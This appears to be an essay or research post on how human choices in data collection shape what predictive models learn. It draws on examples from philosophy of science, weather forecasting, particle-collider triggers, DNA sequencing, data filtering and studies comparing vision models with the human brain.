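The experimenter records only which key the person pressed and which light came on. Each has two possible values, so a session of at least 100 minutes is reduced to 1,200 bits. The experimenter leaves out loud noises, bad smells and the time of day because the theory doesn't include them. Suppes calls the result a model of the data. It keeps only the aspects of the experiment that correspond to something in the theory, and it must pass statistical tests, such as a test of whether the lights favoured each key at a constant rate throughout.

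A video of the same session would contain much more, including the person's yawns and the flicker of the lamp. A predictor trained on the video would have to account for these, while one trained on the 1,200 bits would be given only responses and rewards. Data made to test a theory can therefore contain far more of the human ontology than footage from a camera left running.

### Evidence for whom?

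Historians have gone further and rejected the idea of raw data. Gitelman and Jackson (2013), in *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, open with a line from Geoffrey Bowker, who studies how scientists keep records: "'Raw data' is both an oxymoron and a bad idea." A review from LSE (2013) quotes Gitelman's remark that data are "imagined and enunciated against the seamlessness of phenomena". The world isn't already divided into separate readings, so somebody has to decide what counts as one.

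Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher who studies biological databases, points out in *What Counts as Scientific Data?* (2015) that the Latin word *data* means "things given", although researchers make them. She proposes that an object counts as data if people treat it as potential evidence for some claim and can pass it on to others. Photographs, tables and even a colony of mice can qualify. On this view, whether something is data depends on what people are doing with it at the time.

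Leonelli also sees no clear line between the first marks an instrument makes and the processed versions people share later, because scientists plan for sharing when they choose the instrument. If she is right, a recording is never raw. But her account also gives some support to the raw-data thought experiments, because she stresses that the same data can be evidence for many phenomena, including ones nobody had in mind. A family's picnic video might help a botanist work out when the trees in the background flowered. A predictor would have to account for those trees too, as it would for the smoke in a cooking video.

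### What the scene contributes

The philosopher Kendall Walton argued the other side in 1984, claiming that people literally see their dead relatives in photographs. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* sets out two of his reasons. The first is that if your great-grandmother had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different. The second is that this difference doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, whereas a painter who failed to notice the smile would leave it out. For the same reason, people can be surprised to find a stranger in the background of a holiday picture they took, but not in a portrait they painted.

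An episode from the history of physics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recounts, supports him. Arthur Worthington began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875 by drawing what he saw in flashes of light. The splashes he drew were neat and symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, he was shocked to find irregular ones. He looked through his old drawings and found some irregular splashes there too, which he had dismissed as accidents.

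Photography corrected errors in what Worthington saw, but if he had photographed the splashes from the start and thrown away the irregular pictures as accidents, his collection would have been as misleading as his drawings. Walton's argument covers the link between a scene and its picture, not the later choice of which pictures to keep. It also fits the film cameras of 1984 better than modern cameras that fill in colours with neural networks trained on other pictures.

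The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a way to distinguish what the world contributes to an observation from what the instrument contributes. Under an electron microscope, small dark bodies appear in blood platelets. They could be a by-product of the microscope, but a fluorescence microscope, which relies on different physics, shows the same arrangement of bodies in the same platelets. Hacking argued that it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated processes kept producing the same false pattern.

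When two microscopes show the same dark bodies in platelets, that is good evidence that the pattern does not come from the choices of one instrument's designers. It is weaker evidence about how to divide the world into things. The dark bodies are really there, but a learner could still represent them as separate things or as dense regions of a continuous fluid. The data also depend on a human choice of subject, since people decided to point both microscopes at platelets.

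### Which facts, and what the facts are

Both sides can be right, because choosing which facts to record is different from choosing what the facts are. Write s for the state of the world, f for the observation function and o for the recorded observation:

o = f(s)

People choose f when they build and place the instrument. They also choose when to record and what to keep. After that, the world determines o.

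By a rough count, choosing where, when and in which direction to film leaves most of a video's content to be determined by the scene. The earth's surface has about 510 trillion square metres, so picking one for a camera takes 49 yes-or-no decisions. Choosing a direction to within about a degree takes 15 more, and choosing a starting second within the year takes 25. These choices total about 90 bits, while an hour of video at 8 megabits a second contains about 29 billion. The designers of the camera and the compression software made many other decisions, but they made them once, for every scene.

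Those 90 bits can still matter a great deal because they determine which kinds of facts a predictor will encounter. They might select a kitchen, which is full of things that people arranged, instead of the open sea.

Robert Millikan's measurements of the electron's charge, which the Stanford entry discusses, involved more than one kind of human choice. He designed his experiment on the assumption that charge comes in fixed units, but his measurements of oil drops could still have contradicted this, so the assumption did not decide the result. But he also chose which drops to report. On 16 April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated a charge that disagreed with his other good results and wrote "Won't work". He never published the data for that drop or his reason for leaving it out.

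People sometimes choose the facts that the data record. In a simulator, the programmer sets both the state s and the rules by which it changes, so simulated data depend on people in a way that a photograph of a forest does not.

### Satellites and telescopes

Weather satellites come fairly close to recording without a photographer. A geostationary satellite circles the earth once a day above the equator, so it always faces the same side. It photographs a storm over an empty ocean just as it would one over Paris. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google forecasting model that takes in an hourly mosaic of such images with 11 channels, some in visible light and some in infrared. People chose the channels, which need not match human vision, because they reveal the clouds, temperature and water vapour that forecasters care about.

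Satellites that photograph land involve a few more choices. Many cross each place at about the same local time, often in mid-morning, so that pictures from different days have comparable shadows. A predictor trained on these pictures would have no evening examples. Developers of land datasets also often discard cloudy pictures, which a weather forecaster would want. Roads, fields and cities appear in both kinds of image, though they matter much less for predicting clouds.

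Telescopes that survey the sky mostly record objects that people have no influence on, such as galaxies. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky through six filters that run from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared. The main human artefacts in its pictures are satellite trails, but astronomers chose the mountain for its clear air, and they also chose the filters and the schedule. In a catalogue made from the pictures, software has already sorted the points of light into stars and galaxies. A predictor trained on the catalogue would start with those categories, unlike one trained on the pictures.

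### Weather with and without the equations

Most AI weather models learn from something much further from raw observations. A reanalysis is an estimate of past weather at every point of a regular grid. ERA5, a widely used one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), combines observations from a 12-hour period with a short forecast from a physics-based model, as *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) explains. The system weighs each source by how uncertain it is. For a single temperature, the simplest version of the rule is

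estimate = (b / B + y / Y) / (1 / B + 1 / Y)

where b is the forecast, y is the thermometer reading, and B and Y are the squares of their typical errors. If the forecast is 10 degrees with a typical error of 2, and the thermometer reads 13 degrees with a typical error of 1, the estimate is 12.4 degrees.

Where there is no thermometer nearby, the estimate depends much more on the forecast. *Learning from nature* (2025) notes that physical relationships from the weather model fill the gaps between observations, and AI systems trained on the combined data learn those relationships too. A model trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from equations that people wrote. The data also comes already divided into temperature, wind and humidity, so reanalysis reflects far more human choices than a satellite picture does, even though hardly any people appear in it.

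ECMWF is trying to forecast the weather without physics equations. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes a model that takes in 12 hours of observations and predicts what the instruments will record over the next 12. Its developers preferred satellite data that had been calibrated but not interpreted further. They left out winds estimated from moving clouds, because working out the clouds' height usually requires a physics-based model.

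The equations still slightly influenced which observations the developers kept. For some types of observation, a quality check compared each reading with an ERA5 forecast and removed any that differed wildly. This catches broken thermometers, but it could also remove readings of a real event that the physics-based model did not predict, much as Millikan removed his drop. In a talk, ECMWF (2025) set the goal of keeping physical equations and physics-based forecasts out of quality control as well.

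Forecasts learned this way have become competitive. *AI-DOP*, by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, tested a later version of GraphDOP on June 2022. At the shortest forecast range, its typical error for air temperature two metres above the ground in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics was 1.8 degrees, compared with 2.4 for ECMWF's physics-based model at the same resolution. GraphDOP remained more accurate until the fourth day. Higher in the atmosphere, the physics-based model did better after the first day or so.

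These results support Hacking's argument. A satellite measures radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, and a thermometer measures the air beside it. GraphDOP can predict one from the other only because both depend on the same weather. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its system, ObsCast, estimates current conditions across the United States from satellites, radar and weather stations, and uses no physics-based forecasts, even in training. At stations the researchers held back, ObsCast's temperature estimates had 5.9% less error than the US weather service's hourly analysis.

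The measurements record real weather, but people's choices about where to measure still affect what the models learn. WeatherNext 3 learns surface temperature from about 5,000 airport stations, about 15,000 other stations that are mostly in Europe and North America, and ships and buoys. Rasp and colleagues noticed strong biases in sparsely observed places such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce them, they picked 2,000 places at random for every hour of data and filled in temperatures from ERA5 or ECMWF's more recent analyses. This greatly reduced the biases, but it reintroduced data from the physics-based model.

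ObsCast shows the effect of a different choice, the area to forecast. Its forecasts cover the United States, and at longer ranges they were much worse than the weather service's along the northern edge. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of continuous information about weather entering from Canada. A border drawn by people thus affects the model's errors, even though the model was given no information about countries.

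The choice of variables also reflects human interests. Both systems predict temperature at two metres, a little above head height, because people live near the ground.

### One collision in 40,000

Particle colliders discard far more of their data than weather services do. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second. Recording every crossing in full would produce up to about 40 terabytes a second, according to *Summary of the trigger systems of the Large Hadron Collider experiments* (SMARTHEP Network, 2024). The two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, therefore use systems called triggers to select within moments which crossings to keep. Custom electronics first reduce the 40 million crossings to 100,000 a second. Software then keeps about 1,000 of these, or one in 40,000 of the original crossings, and the data from the rest are permanently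 lost.

Physicists mostly choose what to keep by looking for things they already have names for. *The CMS trigger system* (CMS Collaboration, 2016) describes a first stage that looks for signs of electrons, photons, muons (heavier relatives of the electron), jets (narrow sprays of particles) and a few others. *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation* (Karaca, 2017) shows that ATLAS took its main selection criteria from the theories it was built to test. For example, theory predicted that Higgs bosons would decay into photons and other particles with high momentum perpendicular to the beam, so the trigger favoured those. Karaca uses this to argue against Suppes, whose scheme relates theory to data only after the data have been collected, whereas at ATLAS theory helps determine which data are recorded.

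Selection like this can create a pattern even though every recorded collision is real. Suppose that energetic muons and energetic jets each occur independently in 1% of collisions, and that a trigger keeps any collision with at least one of them. Every kept collision without a jet has a muon, but only 1% of those with a jet do. A predictor trained on the kept collisions would learn to predict a muon whenever there was no jet, even though the two are independent across all collisions.

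Physicists worry about this dependence because a trigger built around known particles might discard an unknown one. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two algorithms, AXOL1TL and CICADA, that CMS uses to look for unusual collisions without specifying what counts as unusual. Both learn from "zero bias" data, which *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes as a random selection of events. AXOL1TL learns to compress a typical collision and rebuild it. Since 2025, its score has been the sum of the squared differences between the original measurements and the rebuilt ones, according to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026). It tends to rebuild collisions less accurately when they are unlike its training data, so those collisions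 get high scores.

The two algorithms selected more than four billion collisions in 2024. Pairs of muons from the Z boson, a well-known particle, stood out clearly among the collisions AXOL1TL selected, and Vami concludes that an algorithm with no model of physics picks out the events a physicist would find interesting. AXOL1TL still depends on physicists' categories, because its inputs are candidate muons and jets that other software has already identified. CICADA uses deposits of energy that have not yet been sorted into such objects.

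A better example of facts coming from the world is a CMS study in which physicists trained a classifier to tell apart two mixtures of real collisions without labelling any single collision. One mixture was likely to contain more of some unusual signal. The most anomalous jets had a mass of about 173 gigaelectronvolts (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) and three prongs, which is what a top quark produces. People had chosen to measure mass and prongs, but they had not trained the classifier to look for top quarks.

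Not every experiment discards as much data this early. LHCb, a smaller one, has removed its first electronic filtering stage and uses software to examine every collision, though it still stores only a fraction. All of these experiments depend on people in a way that telescopes do not, because the collisions occur only when physicists run the machine.

### Letters for molecules

DNA sequence data depend on human choices, even though the four chemical bases exist whether or not anyone reads them. Leonelli discusses the first gel that Fred Sanger and his colleagues used in 1977 to sequence the DNA of a virus. The gel produced stripes on a photosensitive plate, which people translated into the letters G, A, T and C. Researchers have since created many file formats for these letters, suited to different methods and interests.

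The letters used to write a DNA sequence bring very few human concepts into the data. If biologists had used four other symbols, a predictor would have found exactly the same patterns. The sequence also leaves out information such as how the molecule folds and which chemical tags the cell has attached to it, and these omissions matter more than the choice of letters.

People also decide which organisms to sequence, and they favour humans, crops and the germs that make people ill. Evo 2, a model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained to predict the next letter in roughly nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. For safety, its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, which was a judgement about human welfare. The remaining data include the human genome and those of crops that farmers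 have bred for thousands of years, so people are also part of what the data describe.

### A cat's camera and a random one

Animals can make some of the choices that shape a dataset. When a cat wears a camera on its collar, the owner picks the cat, the camera and the day, but the cat decides where to go and what to look at. If it stalks a bird, the bird stays near the middle of the picture, much as a child does in a parent's video. A predictor could reduce its error by representing what interests cats. Human choices still affect the footage, because the camera usually has colours and a frame rate meant for people, and a house cat will record a lot of furniture. A camera on a seabird would record fewer human-made objects, though it might film fishing boats.

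Placing cameras at random would still involve human choices. Suppose a research team has a computer pick random positions for cameras on the earth's surface. The team still has to decide what "random" means. If the program draws latitude and longitude evenly, about a third of the cameras will be more than 60 degrees from the equator, where only about 13% of the earth's surface lies. If it gives every square kilometre an equal chance, about 71% will be at sea. Roughly half of the cameras will be in darkness at any moment, and the team must decide whether to keep the black frames.

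In practice, people also limit what can be selected at random. Barbu and colleagues' app picked rotations at random for ObjectNet, but only for household objects on a list. The zero-bias trigger at CMS picks collisions at random, but only from collisions that physicists have arranged. Random selection keeps a photographer's interest in a particular scene from affecting the data, but people still have to choose the instrument and the range of possibilities.

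### Different standards of freedom

People designed the instrument in all of these cases. The cases differ in what other choices people made and in whether the instrument records people.

| Data | Who or what chose the target? | Position | What is kept | Format | People or their artefacts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather-satellite images | Space and weather agencies | An orbit that agencies chose within the laws of gravity | Nearly everything in view | Visible and infrared channels | Some, such as cities |
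| Sky surveys | Astronomers, following a schedule | A mountain with clear air | Nearly everything | Filters from near ultraviolet to near infrared | Satellite trails |
| Reanalysis | Meteorologists | Every point on a grid | Observations blended with a forecast | Named physical quantities | Very few |
| Direct weather observations | Meteorologists | Airports, towns, ships and orbits | Readings that pass quality checks | Calibrated readings | Very few |
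| Collider events | Physicists | Around the point of collision | About one crossing in 40,000 at ATLAS and CMS | Particle tracks and energies | People cause the collisions |
| DNA sequences | Biologists | Wherever they took the sample | What passes checks and safety rules | Four letters | Human genomes, crops and livestock |
| Animal-worn cameras | People, then the animal | On the animal | Whatever people save | Usually ordinary colour video | Often, if the animal lives near people |
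| Random cameras | Chance, within a range that people set | Chance | Depends on a rule that people wrote | Usually ordinary colour video | Rarely, over most of the earth |

No dataset is free of human choices, and it is hard to see how one could be. An instrument detects some things and not others, and somebody had to build it or decide to read it. Even tree rings, which grow without anyone's help, become a climate record only when someone selects the trees and measures the rings. Under Leonelli's definition, nothing is data until people treat it as evidence, so every dataset necessarily involves human choice. But because this is true of a family video and a survey of galaxies alike, it is little evidence of how much of the human ontology a dataset contains.

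Some data contain no human subject matter, or almost none. Sky surveys contain almost none once software has masked the satellite trails, and most cameras placed at random over the ocean would also record almost none. DNA from wild microbes is another example.

Whether data is tuned to human senses is a separate question. Infrared satellite channels, particle tracks and DNA sequences are not, but the random camera in the ocean is if it uses an ordinary colour sensor. Reanalysis data is not tuned to human senses either, and almost no people appear in it, but its makers built their own understanding of physics into the numbers.

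## How could a human choice in the data become a concept in the model?

Every dataset depends on human choices, but many of those choices could leave a model's concepts unchanged. For example, astronomers choose a mountain for its clear air, but a model can predict the night sky without representing anything about astronomers. A choice affects what a model learns only if it changes which concepts reduce the prediction error. It could do this in at least four ways.

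- Deletion: the data omit a difference between two states of the world, so the predictor cannot learn it.
- Weighting: people keep more of some recordings than of others, and a model of limited size spends its capacity on the distinctions that are common in what they kept.
- Predicting the chooser: the model makes smaller errors if it represents what the photographer or editor wanted.
- Built-in variables: a simulator draws its pictures from quantities that a programmer defined.

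Deleting or weighting data mostly narrows what a predictor can learn about the world. A predictor can learn a concept of what interests people by predicting their choices, and it can learn a programmer's concepts from built-in variables, but neither is certain.

### The selection formula

Write x for a recording, which the observation function produces from the state of the world. Let p(x) be how common each recording would be if people kept everything, and s(x) the probability that they keep recording x. The training data then follow

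q(x) = p(x) s(x) / Z

where Z is the share of all recordings that people keep. If they keep every wedding video and one street video in five, wedding videos become five times as common relative to street videos.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat the whole procedure that produces a model's data as a camera. For a language model, this camera includes what people put on the internet, how developers collect and filter it, and how software splits it into pieces for training. They argue that a good predictor has to model the camera as well as the world, because both affect the observations it predicts.

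Developers can sometimes undo a selection. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that if they know s(x), they can recover the original distribution by weighting each kept example, as long as every example had some chance of being kept. In the wedding case, developers would count each remaining street video five times. But weighting can't restore a kind of video that a filter always rejects, and nobody knows s(x) for the choices photographers made before recording.

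### Deletion

A predictor cannot learn to distinguish two states of the world that always produce the same recording. A predictor trained on ordinary video, for example, cannot learn the ultraviolet pattern on a black-eyed Susan. It can still learn a difference that shows up only later in the video, as a falling box's mass does when the box lands on a cushion.

Deleting something from the data may therefore not keep a model from learning about it. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, a wall holds up the camera but never appears in the footage. A good predictor may still need to represent the wall, because the picture would change if the wall collapsed.

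Deleting data leaves a narrower view, but not necessarily a more human one. It can prevent a predictor from forming concepts that people lack, but it can just as easily remove concepts that people have. For example, a predictor trained on silent film could at best guess a tune from the pianist's fingers.

### Weighting

The mix of recordings can determine what a model represents, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has 1,000 clips of a kitchen. In 300 of them only the position of a cup varies, in 600 only the direction steam drifts varies, and in the other 100 nothing varies. The model can track only one of these two features, and it makes one error for every clip in which the other varies.

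| Clips kept | Only A varies | Only B varies | Errors if it tracks A | Errors if it tracks B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 600 | 600 | 300 | B |
| Every A clip, one B clip in four | 300 | 150 | 150 | 300 | A |

The model should track the steam if the developer keeps more than half of the B clips, and the cup if the developer keeps less than half. The developer may have found steam dull and had no interest in cups. But the filter only determined which of the two features was worth tracking, and the model already had to be able to represent a cup's position.

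A real network might not have to choose between the cup and the steam. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store two features in a single number and then recover them. A network could keep only one feature, or store both by giving one positive values and the other negative values. Storing both works well if the features rarely occur together, because the network cannot represent them at the same time. The cup and the steam never vary in the same clip, so a network might well track both. The limit of one feature is an assumption of the illustration. The abrupt change is more realistic, since the best solution in the toy networks also switched suddenly as the researchers varied how rare and how important the features were.

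Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out a general rule for how a network divides its capacity among features. At its lowest error, a network gives each feature capacity until a little more would reduce the error just as much if it went to another feature. The most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones share dimensions, and the least important get nothing. How many share depends on the data. In their model, a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large can get part of a dimension even if it isn't important enough for a full one. If the features vary more evenly, each gets either a full dimension or none. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) finds that a network may leave out some features even when all of them matter equally.

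These networks are very small, and the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes their capacities from the number of features researchers extract from large trained models. Evidence from larger models mostly concerns facts. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 1.28 million invented biographies into ordinary web text. A language model with 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of its training text, but 80% of them when biographies made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each one about 200 times.

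The researchers compare this to packing a knapsack. The model's capacity goes wherever it reduces the error most, and a biography that appears below a certain frequency is never the best use of it. Discarding some biographies helped because the rest then appeared more often. Recall rose from near zero to about 40% when the researchers kept a random 56% of the biographies, but stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%.

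The threshold falls as models grow. In their experiments, it fell roughly in proportion to model size raised to the power 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. If the same is true of concepts, weighting should matter less for larger predictors. A predictor with enough capacity would track both the cup and the steam, even if the developer considered one of them unimportant.

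### How far does a filter move the data?

The size of a selection can be measured in bits, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log2(q(x)/p(x)) over the kept data. If a fixed rule keeps one image in ten, each kept image becomes ten times as common as before, so the shift is log2(10), or about 3.3 bits per image. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011) derives the general formula, which is the negative logarithm of the share kept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, uses a similar calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* to quantify how strongly any process selects its outcomes.

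Keeping a tenth of the images shifts their distribution by 3.3 bits only if a fixed rule decides which ones to keep. Keeping a random tenth would not shift it at all. Drawing ten images at a time and keeping the best would shift it by at most about 2.0 bits, by a formula in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). This is less than 3.3 bits because a mediocre image can be the best in a weak batch. Meta's cut from 17 billion images to 1.7 billion for DINOv3 was partly random, so 3.3 bits is an upper limit for it.

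Those 3.3 bits can matter even though an uncompressed colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million, because most of the 1.2 million describe exact shades on which few concepts depend. What a limited model should learn depends on which distinctions are common, and a small shift in the data can change that. If the developer in the kitchen example also kept the 100 clips in which nothing varied, the filter shifted the data by only about 0.3 bits per clip, yet it reversed which feature the model should track. A rule that keeps one image in ten can make a feature up to ten times as common, or remove it entirely.

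*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) reports experiments with image encoders trained without captions on 2 billion web pictures, or on a filtered part of them. The researchers connected each encoder to a language model and tested the pair on questions about pictures.

| Pictures kept | Share kept | Shift, in bits per image | Score on charts and text | Score on general questions |
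|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0 | 26.8 | 72.8 |
| Any containing text | 50.3% | 1.0 | 33.2 | 73.0 |
| Charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 6.3 | 40.4 | 70.7 |

With the strictest filter, the encoder scored higher on charts and text than one of the same size that had learned from all the pictures and their captions, which scored 36.1. So selection alone made a network better at representing something people invented. But the language model learned from labelled examples how to answer questions, so the scores show only that the encoder retained useful information about writing, not that it divides a page into letters and words as a reader would.

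Some training methods are especially sensitive to small amounts of information. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) tested contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They attached a random number to each picture and kept it the same in both copies. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning to recognise handwritten digits, because it could match the copies by the number alone. These bits are part of each picture and do not measure a shift between datasets, so the comparison with 3.3 bits is loose.

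In another of their tests, which is closer to a photographer's choice, they put two handwritten digits in each picture and made one larger. When it was four times as wide and tall as the other, the network's accuracy on the small digit fell from 98.7% to 20.3%, only slightly better than an untrained network. Someone who steps closer to a dog might similarly keep a network from learning about the ball beside it. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) finds that developers can influence which features a network learns by changing which pictures it has to tell apart, but that when the network learns one feature better, it often learns another worse.

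The random numbers had little effect on a model that had to reconstruct the whole picture. A model that predicts every pixel of the next frame may be similarly robust. One that predicts only a representation of the frame, as LeCun proposes, may be more vulnerable, since Chen, Luo and Li saw the same problem in preliminary tests of BYOL, which also predicts representations.

Small shifts can also add up if developers repeatedly train a generator on the pictures people pick from its own output. In the simplest case in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026), each round multiplies a picture's frequency by a factor proportional to e^r, where r is a score for how much people like it. If sunsets score one point more than lathes, the ratio of sunsets to lathes grows by a factor of about 2.7 after one round and about 148 after five. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated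 Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that adding real data in every round limits the drift.

None of these figures includes the choice of which pictures to take. The 3.3 bits come from comparing the kept images with the available ones, which people had already thought worth photographing and sharing. Picking one place, direction and second for a camera takes about 90 bits. Much of that is chance, and nobody has measured how much comes from shared human habits, but that part could easily be larger than the filter's 3.3 bits.

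### Predicting the chooser

A filter can also change what a model expects to happen next. Suppose a glass standing at the edge of a table falls in 20% of all recordings. An editor keeps every clip in which it falls and one in ten of the others. If P is the original probability of an outcome, its probability in the kept clips is

P / (P + (1 − P) r)

where r is the keep rate for clips with other outcomes divided by the keep rate for clips with this one. Here P is 0.2 and r is 0.1, so the glass falls in 71% of the kept clips. The formula follows from one in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which uses it to explain when filtering helps a predictor. If the editor had judged the clips only by their opening seconds, before anything happened to the glass, r would be 1. The data would contain more or fewer glasses, but the predictor would still learn that they fall 20% of the time.

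A predictor could account for the 71% by treating glasses as less stable than they are, or by representing the fact that people keep eventful clips. The second explanation also covers dogs beside ponds and candles beside curtains, so it may take less capacity than a separate correction for each. It becomes more useful if the data also include security footage, in which the glass falls only 20% of the time, because the predictor then does best by separating how glasses behave from which clips editors prefer.

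Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Detecting and Identifying Selection Structure in Sequential Data* that such a hidden aim can leave a recognisable pattern. Suppose an editor prefers clips whose opening and ending match in mood, such as sunshine followed by laughter. Sunshine and laughter then go together in the kept clips, even if neither affects the other. Some of the laughter follows a joke. If sunshine made people laugh, laughter without a joke would suggest that the sun had been shining. If only the editor's taste links sunshine and laughter, then once you know that someone laughed, knowing whether there was a joke doesn't help you guess the weather. With enough data and some conditions on how the events are connected, this kind of test can distinguish selection from cause and effect. The researchers built an algorithm that does this and tried it on real music, in which a composer's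 aims link notes that might otherwise be unrelated.

People who take photographs and videos also leave clues through camera settings and movement. Ramos and colleagues could also predict a photograph's exposure and focal length from encoders' representations better than chance. In *Seeing without Pixels*, Xue, Grauman and colleagues (2025) found that the camera's path alone helps identify what a video shows. But an algorithm designed to detect selection is not evidence that an ordinary video predictor learns to represent an editor's aims. A network can also encode a focal length without representing why anybody chose it.

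Predicting the chooser is the most plausible way for selection to produce a human concept in a model, because the model then has to represent what interests people. Its other concepts could still be very strange. For example, a model might predict exactly when a parent will start filming and still represent the birthday cake as a list of occupied positions.

### Variables that a programmer wrote

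A simulator's pictures contain only what its variables and drawing rules produce. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) describes a program that learns to generate camera images from physical states. To make its training data, the designers choose states at random, each equally likely, and record the image for each. A 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image has 9,216 values, all determined by a much shorter list of physical quantities.

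That program receives the list, but a predictor would receive only the images. It could save a great deal of capacity by inferring a few underlying quantities from them. However, Locatello and colleagues' theorem implies that other lists could fit the images equally well, so the predictor will arrive at the programmer's quantities only if its training method happens to favour them.

Even then, recovering the program's variables gives a predictor human concepts only to the extent that those variables correspond to things people have concepts for. A predictor that recovers the positions of solid boxes has concepts anyone would recognise, but one that recovers the pressure in every one of a million cells of air could still have no concept of a smoke ring.

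## Do models trained on less human-shaped data have less human concepts?

Researchers can test whether human choices in the data affect a model's concepts by training identical models on different data and comparing how closely each resembles people. They have measured this by how well a model's activity predicts activity in human brains, whether it treats objects as similar when people do, and whether impossible events raise its prediction error. These measures of a model's concepts are indirect, and few of the experiments change only the data.

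### Photographs, satellite images and cells

In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of DINOv3, Meta's self-supervised image encoder. Each copy had 300 million parameters, started from random values and learned from 10 million images. One was trained on everyday photographs from DINOv3's usual training set, another on satellite images in which each pixel covers 60 centimetres of ground, and the third on microscope images of cells that biologists had stained with fluorescent dyes.

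The researchers then gave each model pictures that volunteers had viewed during brain recordings. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 scenes in an fMRI scanner, which locates brain activity by tracking blood flow. Four people had viewed 22,500 pictures of objects while MEG sensors measured the brain's magnetic field to record when it was active.

The encoding score measures how well the model's activity predicts the brain's. If X holds the model's activity for each picture and Y the brain's responses, a program finds the weights W that minimise

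‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the second term keeps the weights small, so that the program does not simply memorise noise. It then predicts the responses to pictures it has not used. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses, so 1 would be perfect.

The spatial score is the correlation between a brain region's distance from V1, where visual signals first reach the cortex, and the depth of the model layer that best predicts that region. It is high if early layers best predict V1 and later layers best predict regions further away. The temporal score uses time instead of distance, so it is high if early layers best predict the brain's first responses to a picture and later layers best predict its later ones.

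The largest DINOv3 model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 billion photographs. Its encoding score averaged only 0.09 across the brain, up from 0.03 before training, but reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point. Its spatial score was about 0.4 and its temporal score was 0.96.

Training raised every brain-similarity score for the three smaller copies, whether they were trained on everyday photographs, satellite images or cell images, but the copy trained on photographs had the highest result on all three scores. Its advantage appeared in most brain regions, from V1 to part of the prefrontal cortex. The satellite and cell models partly converged with the brain in early visual areas. Raugel and colleagues suggest that simple visual patterns common to all these images are enough to produce this partial convergence.

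The test pictures were also everyday photographs, which weakens the support this result seems to give to the objection to raw data. A model trained on cells has never had to tell a dog from a sofa, and may represent both as little more than texture. Its low score suggests that it lacks concepts for what is in the test pictures, but is little evidence of whether its concepts of cells differ from a biologist's. The volunteers were also far more familiar with dogs and sofas than with stained cells.

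The three collections also can't be ranked neatly by how much human choice went into them. Nobody framed the satellite images, which the researchers drew at random from a large archive, although they come in ordinary colours. The cell images show nothing from everyday life, but biologists chose which parts to stain, so that separate channels show the nucleus or the mitochondria. If any kind of human choice made a model more human-like, models trained on the cell images should have resembled people fairly closely. The results better fit the narrower claim that models come to resemble people when they learn from the sort of scenes people see.

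Earlier comparisons mostly used ready-made networks that differed in architecture, training method and data at once. Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) separated these factors as far as they could among 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation in brains and machines*. Very different architectures predicted brain activity about equally well when other factors were the same, while the choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect. But the researchers also found that networks with clearly different representations could get similar scores for predicting brain activity, and warned that the usual methods of comparing networks with brains may be too flexible.

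### What can a high similarity score hide?

A network may need only a few broad features to resemble the brain. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions of representation that recurred across networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. When they reduced each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions, its similarity to the brain hardly changed. This somewhat supports the natural abstraction hypothesis, since very different networks learned the same features, and these were the features they shared with people. But ten dimensions could hardly hold a separate concept for each kind of everyday object.

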